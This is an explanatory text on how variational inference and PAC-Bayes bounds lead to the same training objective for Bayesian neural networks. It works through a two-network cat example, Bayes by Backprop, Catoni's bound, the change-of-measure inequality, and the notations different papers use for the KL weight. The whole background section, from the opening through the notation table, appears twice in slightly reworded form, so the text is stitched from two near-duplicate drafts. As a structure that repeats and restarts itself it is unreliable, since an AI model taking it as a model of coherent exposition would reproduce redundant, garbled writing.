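# Variational inference and PAC-Bayes: the shared objective and the choice of its KL weight

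## Background: networks with uncertain weights, log loss and the KL penalty

Variational inference is a method from Bayesian statistics for approximating a probability distribution that is too hard to compute exactly. PAC-Bayes is a body of theorems in machine learning that give upper limits on a predictor's error on unseen data. Their aims and assumptions differ, but for a neural network both lead to nearly the same training objective, which is to minimize the average loss on the training data plus a penalty for moving away from a distribution chosen before training. A constant sets the weight of that penalty, and its value can differ between the two theories.

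Training an ordinary neural network produces one value for each of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights. This is useful because a finite training set rarely singles out one setting of the weights. Many settings fit the examples about equally well but give different predictions on inputs unlike those examples, and a single network's prediction doesn't show this disagreement. With a distribution q over weights, one can draw several settings and average their predictions. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, compare this to an ensemble of infinitely many networks, and they wanted it partly because ordinary networks make overconfident predictions.

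### Log loss and the two risks

A network is a probability model when it outputs a probability for each possible answer. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9, 1.204 for a probability of 0.3, and zero for a probability of 1. Log loss is the cross-entropy loss in classification and, up to constants, squared error in regression with Gaussian noise.

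Suppose a network that classifies whether a photograph shows a cat has only two possible weight settings, A and B. On two labelled training photographs, network A gives the correct labels probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and network B gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The training risk is the average loss over the n training examples, which is 0.164 for A and 0.857 for B.

The true risk is the expected loss on new data from the same source. If A gives the correct label probability 0.8 on half of all photographs and 0.5 on the other half, its true risk is 0.458, nearly three times its training risk. Outside invented examples, nobody can compute the true risk because nobody knows the distribution that produces the data, so learning theory studies what can be inferred about the risk without knowing that distribution.

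### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The likelihood of a setting is the probability it gives to all the training labels together, which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for A and 0.18 for B. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the negative log-likelihood equals n times the training risk. This identity lets a Bayesian quantity and a learning-theory quantity appear in the same formula.

The prior is the distribution over weights fixed before anyone looks at the data. Say it gives A and B a half each. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales so that the results add up to one:

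$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Here, dividing 0.36 and 0.09 by their sum, 0.45, gives a posterior of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. The sum is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. The posterior is right if the prior and the likelihood are right. A model is misspecified when no setting of its weights reproduces the true data distribution, and this is hard to rule out for neural networks.

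A distribution over networks has two different losses. The average loss is the expected loss of one network drawn at random. For the second photograph and the posterior just computed, it is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.204 = 0.419. The loss of the average is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the networks give the correct label, which here is −ln 0.70 = 0.357. It is never larger than the average loss. The training objective uses the average loss, while people who deploy Bayesian networks usually predict with the averaged probabilities.

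For two settings, the divisor was a sum of two terms. For a real network, it is an integral over all the weights at once, and a grid with only ten values for each of a thousand weights already has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points. A few well-placed points aren't enough either, because the posterior tends to have many separate peaks (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*). We can easily evaluate the prior times the likelihood at any one setting of the weights, but we can't feasibly compute the integral or the posterior averages that predictions require.

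### The KL penalty and the variational family

Variational inference replaces the integral with a search. One picks a family of manageable distributions, the variational family, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\!\left[\ln \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Moving from the even prior to the posterior (0.8, 0.2) costs 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193. Putting everything on A costs ln 2 = 0.693.

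The search seems to need the posterior, the very thing that is missing. It does not, because the unknown p(D) enters the divergence from q to the posterior only as an additive constant. Minimising that divergence is the same as maximising

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\ln p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p),$$

where p(w) is the prior. The name stands for evidence lower bound, since the ELBO never exceeds ln p(D). In the cat example ln 0.45 is −0.799. The posterior attains this value exactly, while staying at the prior and betting everything on A both score −1.022.

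Nearly every practical method for networks uses Gaussians. The mean-field family treats all weights as independent and gives each its own mean and standard deviation, so a million weights need two million numbers. A Gaussian that also tracked the correlation between every pair would need about 500 billion. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2025) uses fewer than mean-field, with one standard deviation for the whole network. The KL divergence between Gaussians has a simple formula. For one weight with prior mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a q with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, it is 0.818.

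### Training a Gaussian q

Gradient descent needs the derivative of an expected loss with respect to the means and standard deviations of q, but the random draw of the weights depends on those parameters. Blundell and colleagues, building on work by Graves in 2011 and by Hinton and van Camp in 1993, solved this by drawing noise from a fixed distribution and computing the weights from the noise and the parameters. Each step of their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, goes as follows.

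1. Draw a noise value ε for every weight from a standard normal distribution.
2. Set w = μ + σε, with σ = ln(1 + e^ρ) so that the standard deviation stays positive whatever value ρ takes. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.6, the weight is 0.7.
3. Evaluate the cost at that w: ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w).
4. Find the derivative of the cost with respect to w by ordinary backpropagation. Pass it unchanged to μ, and multiplied by ε/(1 + e^(−ρ)) to ρ. Add to each the derivative that comes from q(w) depending on μ and ρ directly.
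5. Move μ and ρ a small step downhill.

Because the distribution of ε does not depend on μ or ρ, the weight is now a differentiable function of both, and the gradient from a single draw is correct on average. The method uses about twice as many parameters as ordinary training. In 2015 it performed about as well as dropout, a standard regularisation method, on handwritten digits. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) has since used Gaussian distributions over weights in language models with seven billion parameters.

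Networks train on minibatches, small subsets of the data, but the KL penalty applies once to the whole dataset. If there are M minibatches, each should carry a share of the penalty, with the shares adding up to one. Graves gave each minibatch a share of 1/M, while Blundell and colleagues preferred to put most of the penalty on the first minibatches and very little on the last. Applying the full penalty to every minibatch by mistake multiplies the KL weight by M.

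### What a PAC statement promises

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC statement has the form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the true risk is no larger than some quantity. Foong, Burt and Antorán (2021), in *An Introduction to PAC-Bayes*, begin with the easiest case, a predictor fixed before the sample arrives and a loss between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

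$$R \le r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A classifier that gets 5% of 10,000 fresh images wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most 6.4%, at δ = 0.05. An upper bound like this, computed from data and holding with a stated probability, is called a risk certificate. The probability is over the random draw of the images. The data distribution is fixed but unknown, and the theorem requires no prior beliefs about it, only that the examples are drawn from it independently.

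That guarantee covers one predictor chosen in advance, but training chooses the predictor after seeing the data. Training therefore needs a guarantee that holds, with high probability, for all candidates simultaneously. Foong and colleagues warn against confusing this with a guarantee that holds with high probability for each candidate separately. For a finite list of M candidates, replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(2M/δ) gives the simultaneous guarantee. With a million candidates, the margin in the example grows only from 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. But a network has infinitely many possible weight settings, so ln M is infinite and the bound is useless.

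PAC-Bayes replaces the count of candidates with the KL divergence. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from a bound due to Olivier Catoni for losses between 0 and C. Fix a prior and a number λ > 0 before seeing the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution q at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[R(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(w)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda C^2}{8n}.$$

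The bound covers every q, including one that an optimiser picked by looking at the training data. The prior need not express anyone's beliefs; a poor one only makes the bound loose. The last term, the moment term, depends on λ and on how widely the loss can vary, but not on q. Log loss has no ceiling C because a network can give the observed label a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so this version of the bound does not apply to it without changes.

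### The shared objective and its constant

Only two terms on the right of Catoni's bound change with q. Dropping the others leaves

$$J_\lambda(q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[r(w)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)}{\lambda}.$$

With log loss and λ = n, this is the ELBO divided by −n. The data weight η = λ/n is how heavily the objective counts the data relative to Bayes' rule, so η = 2 treats each example as if it had occurred twice. The temperature T = n/λ = 1/η multiplies the KL penalty when the data term is the total log loss. Bayes' rule corresponds to η = T = 1. Temperatures below 1 are called cold and those above 1 warm.

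When q can be any distribution, the minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to the prior times exp(−λr(w)). In the cat example, the odds of A over B are 2^λ. Bayes' rule, with λ = n = 2, gives 4 to 1. Doubling λ gives 16 to 1, and halving it gives 2 to 1.

For log loss, exp(−λr(w)) is the likelihood raised to the power 1/T, so this Gibbs posterior is a tempered posterior. Cheng and colleagues call a posterior cold when both the likelihood and the prior are raised to the power 1/T, with T below 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the two posteriors differ only in prior width, because raising a Gaussian density to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T.

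The size of the constant matters a lot for networks because the penalty is summed over the weights and the data term is not. If each of a million weights contributed the 0.818 computed above, the total penalty would be 818,000. Dividing by λ = 50,000, the size of the training set, this adds 16.4 to the objective. By comparison, guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a log loss of only 2.3.

Multiplying an objective by a positive number does not change where its minimum lies, so authors can attach the constant to the loss, to the penalty or to neither. All three conventions are in use, often with the same Greek letter. The comparison also includes two other papers. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) introduces IVON, an optimiser that trains a Gaussian q with about as much compute as ordinary training. The other is *Overfitting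 and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026).

| Source | Symbol there | What it does | Symbol here | Value at Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alquier | λ | divides the KL penalty; data term is the average loss | λ | n |
| Shen and colleagues | λ, "effective sample size" | multiplies the average loss | λ | n |
| Pitas and Arbel (2022), in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* | λ | divides the KL penalty, together with n | η | 1 |
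| Harvey and colleagues | κ | multiplies the total log-likelihood | η | 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | λ | multiplies the KL penalty | T | 1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | T | raises likelihood and prior to the power 1/T | T, for cold posteriors | 1 |

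## Background: networks with uncertain weights, log loss and the KL penalty

Variational inference is a method from Bayesian statistics for approximating a probability distribution that is too hard to compute exactly. PAC-Bayes is a body of machine learning theorems that give an upper limit on a predictor's error on data it has not seen. Their aims and assumptions differ, but for a neural network both lead to nearly the same training objective, which is to minimize the average loss on the training data plus a penalty for moving away from a distribution chosen before training. A constant sets the weight of that penalty, and the two theories can lead to different values for it.

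An ordinary neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training gives each weight one value. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution q over the weights. This is useful because a finite training set rarely determines a single setting of the weights. Many settings fit the examples about equally well but give different predictions for inputs unlike those examples, and a single network gives only one of those predictions. With q, one can draw several settings and average their predictions. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) compare this to an ensemble of infinitely many networks. They were motivated partly by the overconfident predictions of plain networks.

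### Log loss and the two risks

A network is a probability model if it outputs a probability for each possible answer. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, 0.3 gives 1.204, and 1 gives 0. Log loss is the same as cross-entropy loss in classification and, up to constants, squared error in regression with Gaussian noise.

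Suppose the weights have only two possible settings, A and B, and the task is to tell whether a photograph shows a cat. On two labelled training photographs, network A gives the correct labels probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and network B gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The training risk is the average loss over the n training examples, which is 0.164 for A and 0.857 for B.

The true risk is the expected loss on new data from the same source. If A assigns the correct label probability 0.8 on half of all photographs and 0.5 on the other half, its true risk is 0.458, nearly three times its training risk. Outside invented examples, we can't compute the true risk because we don't know the distribution that produces the data.

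### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The likelihood of a setting is the probability it gives to all the training labels together, which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for A and 0.18 for B. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so minus the log-likelihood equals n times the training risk. This identity lets the log-likelihood from Bayesian inference and the training risk from learning theory appear in the same formula.

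The prior is the distribution over weights fixed before anyone looks at the data. Say it gives A and B a half each. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales so that the results add up to one:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Dividing 0.36 and 0.09 by their sum, 0.45, gives a posterior of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. The sum is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. The posterior is correct if the prior and the likelihood are correct. A model is misspecified when no setting of its weights reproduces the true data distribution, which is hard to rule out for neural networks.

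A distribution over networks has two losses that are easy to confuse. For the second photograph and the posterior just computed, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.204 = 0.419, which is the expected loss of one network drawn at random. The loss of the average prediction is the negative logarithm of the averaged probability, 0.70, which is 0.357. It is never larger than the average loss. The training objective uses the average loss, although people who deploy Bayesian networks usually predict with the averaged probabilities.

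With two settings, the divisor was a sum of two terms, but for a real network it is an integral over all the weights. A grid with only ten values for each of a thousand weights has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) note in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* that the posterior also tends to have many separate peaks, so a few well-placed points are not enough either. Prior times likelihood is easy to evaluate at any one setting, but the integral is intractable, and so are the posterior averages that predictions require.

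### The KL penalty and the variational family

Variational inference replaces the integral with a search. One picks a family of manageable distributions, the variational family, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\!\left[\ln \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Moving from the even prior to the posterior (0.8, 0.2) costs 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193. Putting everything on A costs ln 2 = 0.693.

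The search seems to need the posterior, the very thing that is missing. It does not, because the unknown p(D) enters the divergence from q to the posterior only as an additive constant. Minimising that divergence is the same as maximising

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\ln p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p),$$

where p(w) is the prior. The name stands for evidence lower bound, since the ELBO never exceeds ln p(D). In the cat example ln 0.45 is −0.799. The posterior attains this value exactly, while staying at the prior and betting everything on A both score −1.022.

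Most variational methods for networks use Gaussians. The mean-field family treats all weights as independent and gives each its own mean and standard deviation, so a million weights need two million numbers. A Gaussian that also tracked the correlation between every pair of weights would need about 500 billion. Some papers simplify further, such as *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2025), which uses one standard deviation for all the weights. The KL divergence between Gaussians has a simple formula. For one weight, if the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and q has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the divergence is 0.818.

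### Training a Gaussian q

Gradient descent needs the derivative of an expected loss with respect to the means and standard deviations of q. This is awkward to compute because the random draw of the weights depends on these parameters. Blundell and colleagues, building on work by Graves in 2011 and by Hinton and van Camp in 1993, got round this by drawing random noise from a distribution that does not depend on these parameters, then computing the weights from the noise. Each step of their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, goes as follows.

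1. Draw a noise value ε for every weight from a standard normal distribution.
2. Set w = μ + σε, with σ = ln(1 + e^ρ) so that the standard deviation stays positive whatever value ρ takes. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.6, the weight is 0.7.
3. Evaluate the cost at that w: ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w).
4. Find the derivative of the cost with respect to w by ordinary backpropagation. Pass it unchanged to μ, and multiplied by ε/(1 + e^(−ρ)) to ρ. Add to each the derivative that comes from q(w) depending on μ and ρ directly.
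5. Move μ and ρ a small step downhill.

Since the distribution of ε does not depend on μ or ρ, the weight is a differentiable function of both, and the gradient from a single draw of ε equals the true gradient on average. The method needs about twice as many parameters as ordinary training. In 2015 it performed about as well as dropout, a standard regularisation method, on handwritten digits. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) have since used a Gaussian distribution over the weights to train language models with seven billion parameters (*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*).

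Networks train on minibatches, small slices of the data, but the objective counts the KL penalty only once for the whole dataset. If there are M minibatches, the loss on each should therefore include a share of the penalty, with the shares adding up to one. Graves gave each minibatch a share of 1/M, while Blundell and colleagues preferred to give the first minibatches large shares and the last ones almost none. Applying the full penalty to every minibatch unintentionally multiplies the KL weight by M.

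### What a PAC statement promises

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC statement has the form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the true risk is no larger than some quantity. Foong, Burt and Antorán (2021), in *An Introduction to PAC-Bayes*, begin with the easiest case, a predictor fixed before the sample arrives and a loss between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

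$$R \le r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a classifier that gets 5% of 10,000 fresh images wrong, this bounds the true error rate at 6.4%, with δ = 0.05. Such a bound, computed from data and holding with a stated probability, is called a risk certificate. The probability is over the random sampling of the images. The theorem requires no prior beliefs about the data distribution, which is unknown but fixed. It assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from that distribution.

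That guarantee covers one predictor chosen in advance, but training chooses the predictor after seeing the data. The guarantee must therefore hold, with high probability, for all candidates simultaneously. Foong and colleagues warn against confusing this with a guarantee that holds with high probability for each candidate separately. For a finite list of M candidates, it is enough to replace ln(2/δ) with ln(2M/δ). With a million candidates, the margin in the example grows from 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. But a network has infinitely many possible weight settings, so the ln M term makes this bound useless.

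PAC-Bayes replaces the count of candidates with the KL divergence. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from a bound due to Olivier Catoni for losses between 0 and C. Fix a prior and a number λ > 0 before seeing the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution q at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[R(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(w)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda C^2}{8n}.$$

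The bound holds for every q, including one that an optimiser chose using the training data. The prior need not express anyone's beliefs, and a poor one only makes the bound loose. The last term, the moment term, depends on λ and on how widely the loss can vary, but not on q. Log loss has no upper limit C, because a network can give the observed label a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so this version of the bound does not apply to it without changes.

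### The shared objective and its constant

Only two terms on the right of Catoni's bound change with q. Dropping the others leaves

$$J_\lambda(q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[r(w)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)}{\lambda}.$$

With log loss and λ = n, this objective is the ELBO divided by −n. The data weight η = λ/n is how heavily the objective counts the data relative to Bayes' rule, so η = 2 counts each example twice. The temperature T = n/λ = 1/η multiplies the KL penalty when the data term is the total log loss. Bayes' rule corresponds to η = T = 1. Temperatures below 1 are called cold, and those above 1 are called warm.

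When q can be any distribution, the minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to the prior times exp(−λr(w)). In the cat example, the odds of A over B are 2 to the power λ. Bayes' rule, with λ = n = 2, gives 4 to 1. Doubling λ gives 16 to 1, and halving it gives 2 to 1.

For log loss, exp(−λr(w)) is the likelihood raised to the power 1/T, so this Gibbs posterior is a tempered posterior. Cheng and colleagues use "cold posterior" to mean one that raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, with T below 1. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, the two posteriors differ only in prior width, because raising the prior to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T.

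The size of the constant matters a great deal for networks because the penalty is summed over weights, while the average loss is not. If each of a million weights contributed the 0.818 computed above, the total penalty would be 818,000. With a training set of 50,000 examples and λ set to the same number, the penalty would add 16.4 to the objective, whereas assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a log loss of only 2.3.

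Multiplying an objective by a positive number does not move its minimum, so the constant can go on either the loss or the penalty. Papers do both, often with the same Greek letter. The comparison also includes *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IVON, an optimiser that trains a Gaussian q using about the same computing resources as ordinary training. Two other works in the comparison, *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (Pitas and Arbel, 2022) and *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026), both use λ for something other than the λ above.

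| Source | Symbol there | What it does | Symbol here | Value at Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alquier | λ | divides the KL penalty; the data term is the average loss | λ | n |
| Shen and colleagues | λ, "effective sample size" | multiplies the average loss | λ | n |
| Pitas and Arbel | λ | divides the KL penalty, together with n | η | 1 |
| Harvey and colleagues | κ | multiplies the total log-likelihood | η | 1 |
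| Zhu and colleagues | λ | multiplies the KL penalty | T | 1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | T | raises likelihood and prior to the power 1/T | T, for cold posteriors | 1 |

The terms in the row for Zhu and colleagues play the same roles as those in the other rows but are not identical to them. Their data term is the number of examples times the binary entropy of the training error rate, in bits. This is the log loss of a model that predicts a label and takes the probability of a flip to be its training error rate, so a 10% error rate gives 0.47 bits per example. Zhu and colleagues use η for a noise level, while Harvey and colleagues use it for a list of hyperparameters.

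It is easy to make mistakes when converting between notations by hand. Pitas and Arbel point out that their λ is the inverse of the usual temperature, but then describe the cold posterior effect as the finding that λ far above 1 gives worse test performance, when in their notation it should be better. In the reinforcement learning work of Venkatkrishna and colleagues, the loss comes from rewards and there is no likelihood, so no value of λ corresponds to Bayes' rule. There, λ is a tuning parameter, commonly set around 10⁹.

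With log loss, setting λ = n gives the KL penalty the same weight as Bayes' rule does. Catoni's bound, however, is tightest at a λ that depends on the KL penalty, δ and the range of the loss, and which need not equal n. When do Bayes' rule and a generalisation bound give the penalty the same weight, and how does the trained network change when they don't?

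## How Bayes' rule and a generalisation bound lead to the same objective

Bayes' rule and a generalisation bound give the KL penalty the same weight when the loss is log loss, λ equals n, and three more conditions hold. This is surprising at first, because Bayes' rule does not address unseen data and a PAC-Bayes bound requires no belief about the weights. The match arises because both derivations apply the same identity for the KL divergence to different functions of the weights.

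### From Bayes' rule to the objective

Start with the divergence from q to the posterior and replace the posterior by its formula from Bayes' rule:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p(w \mid D)) &= \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(w) - \ln p(w \mid D)] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(w) - \ln p(D \mid w) - \ln p(w) + \ln p(D)] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p(D \mid w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) + \ln p(D) \\
&= n\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) + \ln p(D).
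\end{aligned}$$

The third line collects ln q(w) − ln p(w) into the KL penalty and moves ln p(D) outside the expectation, since it does not depend on w. The fourth uses the fact that the negative log-likelihood is n times the training risk. Rearranging gives

$$n\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p(w \mid D)) - \ln p(D).$$

The left side is the negative ELBO, which is n times the shared objective at λ = n. On the right, only the divergence to the posterior depends on q, and it is zero when q is the posterior and positive otherwise. The exact posterior therefore minimises the objective, and the minimum of the negative ELBO is −ln p(D), the negative log marginal likelihood.

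In the cat example, putting all the probability on network A gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.8) = 0.223 from the posterior. Adding the negative log evidence, 0.799, gives 1.022, which matches the negative ELBO of that choice.

This derivation does not refer to unseen data or to the source of the examples. The n appears because the log-likelihood of n examples is a sum of n terms. Once the prior and likelihood are fixed, there is no constant left to choose. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) starts from this minimisation problem as an alternative description of the Bayesian posterior, then generalises it by replacing the log loss with another loss and n with a free constant.

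### The change-of-measure inequality

A bound on true risk has to cover a q that training chose after seeing the data. The main tool is an inequality that replaces an average under q with an average under the prior, at the price of the KL penalty. For any function h of the weights for which the right side is finite,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[h(w)] \le \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) + \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{h(w)}\right].$$

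To prove it, reweight the prior by e^h and divide by the total so that it remains a distribution:

$$p_h(w) = \frac{p(w)\,e^{h(w)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{h}]}.$$

The divergence from q to this new distribution is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p_h) = \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) - \mathbb{E}_q[h(w)] + \ln \mathbb{E}_p[e^{h(w)}].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right side is at least zero, and rearranging gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only when q = p_h.

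For example, suppose h is 5 at one setting with prior probability 1/1000, and 0 everywhere else. If q puts all its probability on that setting, the left side is 5. The KL penalty is ln 1000 = 6.91 and the last term is 0.14, so the right side is 7.05. In general, q can reach a high average of h only by concentrating where h is large. The KL penalty is large if such settings are rare under the prior, and the last term is large if they are common.

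The inequality is usually named after Donsker and Varadhan. Alquier traces the general version to them and the version for finite sets to Kullback. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, gives the same short proof. The Bayesian derivation is the special case h(w) = ln p(D | w). The reweighted prior is then the posterior, the last term is ln p(D), and the inequality becomes ELBO ≤ ln p(D).

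### From the inequality to a bound on true risk

The bound comes from setting h(w) = λ(R(w) − r(w)), where R(w) is the true risk of w and r(w) is its training risk.

1. The change-of-measure inequality gives, for every dataset and every q,

$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_q[R(w)] - \mathbb{E}_q[r(w)]\right) \le \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) + \ln Z(D), \qquad Z(D) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\!\left[e^{\lambda(R(w) - r(w))}\right].$$

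2. Z(D) varies with the dataset but does not involve q, and it is never negative. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, Z(D) is at most its mean divided by δ.
3. Take the logarithm of that limit, put it in place of ln Z(D) and divide by λ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, for every q at once,

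$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_q[r(w)] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \Psi(\lambda, n)\right],$$

$$\Psi(\lambda, n) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\!\left[e^{\lambda(R(w) - r'(w))}\right].$$

Here D′ is an imaginary fresh dataset of n examples, r′ is the training risk on it, and Ψ is the moment term. Germain, Bach and colleagues present the theorem in this form in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) and credit it to Alquier and co-authors.

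Only the second step uses probability, and it involves a quantity that does not contain q, so one application of Markov's inequality covers every q. That step also requires a prior that does not depend on D. If the prior depended on D, the mean of Z(D) would no longer be an average of fixed-weight terms under one prior, and the formula for Ψ would be wrong.

The proof does not assume that the examples are independent. Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* and apply the theorem to time series. Independence does help to bound Ψ, which depends on the unknown data distribution. If the examples are independent and the loss lies between 0 and C, Ψ is at most λ²C²/(8n), and the theorem becomes Catoni's bound. Log loss is unbounded, so controlling Ψ for it requires further assumptions.

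### The minimiser of the bound

As in Catoni's bound, only the training risk and the KL penalty depend on q, so one can minimise the bound without knowing Ψ. Putting h(w) = −λr(w) into the identity from the proof gives

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel \rho_\lambda) - \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-\lambda r(w)}\right],$$

where ρ_λ is the Gibbs posterior, proportional to p(w) exp(−λr(w)). The divergence on the right is zero at q = ρ_λ, so the Gibbs posterior is the minimiser.

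For log loss with λ = n, exp(−λr(w)) is the likelihood, the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior, and the expectation on the right is p(D). Substituting the minimiser into the bound gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_n}[R(w)] \le \frac{1}{n}\left[-\ln p(D) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \Psi(n, n)\right].$$

Several people contributed to this connection. Zhang studied an estimator that minimises, over a chosen set of distributions, the total log loss plus a constant times the KL penalty. The constant, also written λ, is the temperature T. According to Germain and colleagues, Zhang noted that log loss leads to the Bayesian posterior but did not connect this to the marginal likelihood.

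In *The Safe Bayesian*, Grünwald (2012) studied models that are wrong but useful. He raised the likelihood to a power η, which he called the learning rate, with η = 1 giving standard Bayes. He also rewrote the expected log loss of sequential Bayesian prediction as a training risk plus a KL penalty, and remarked that the resulting inequality was familiar from PAC-Bayes. Germain and colleagues then derived explicit bounds on the true risk that contain the marginal likelihood. Pitas and Arbel call them the first to connect the two fields, but Germain and colleagues list Zhang and Grünwald, along with Seeger's thesis, as forerunners.

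### Conditions for agreement

Variational inference and the minimisation of a PAC-Bayes bound give the same q if all of the following hold.

1. The loss in the bound is log loss.
2. The bound is linear in the KL penalty, or it is Catoni's exponential form with its parameter matched to the range of the loss.
3. λ = n.
4. Both use the same prior, and nobody adjusted it to the training data.
5. Both search the same family of distributions q.

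Setting λ = n gives the Bayesian posterior when the loss is the negative log-likelihood, up to an additive constant, so the scale of the loss matters. For example, if a regression model assumes Gaussian noise of variance 1, its log loss is half the squared error plus a constant. Using the full squared error in the bound with λ = n doubles the weight of the data, so the minimiser is the posterior at η = 2, which is the Bayesian posterior for noise of variance 1/2. If the loss is not a log-likelihood at all, such as the error rate of a classifier, this reason for choosing λ = n does not apply.

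Catoni's exponential form needs a condition because its constant is not λ. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a number β > 0 chosen in advance, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(w)] \le \frac{1}{1 - e^{-\beta}}\left[1 - \exp\!\left(-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(w)] - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)\right].$$

The right side of the bound increases with the sum of βn times the average training risk and the KL penalty, so its minimiser is the Gibbs posterior with λ = βn. A loss between a and b must first be rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1, which divides it by b − a and makes λ on the original scale βn/(b − a). Setting β = b − a then gives λ = n. If the range is 4 wide and β is 1, the minimiser is the posterior at T = 4. Germain and colleagues confine log loss to a range by giving zero prior probability to any weights whose loss falls outside it.

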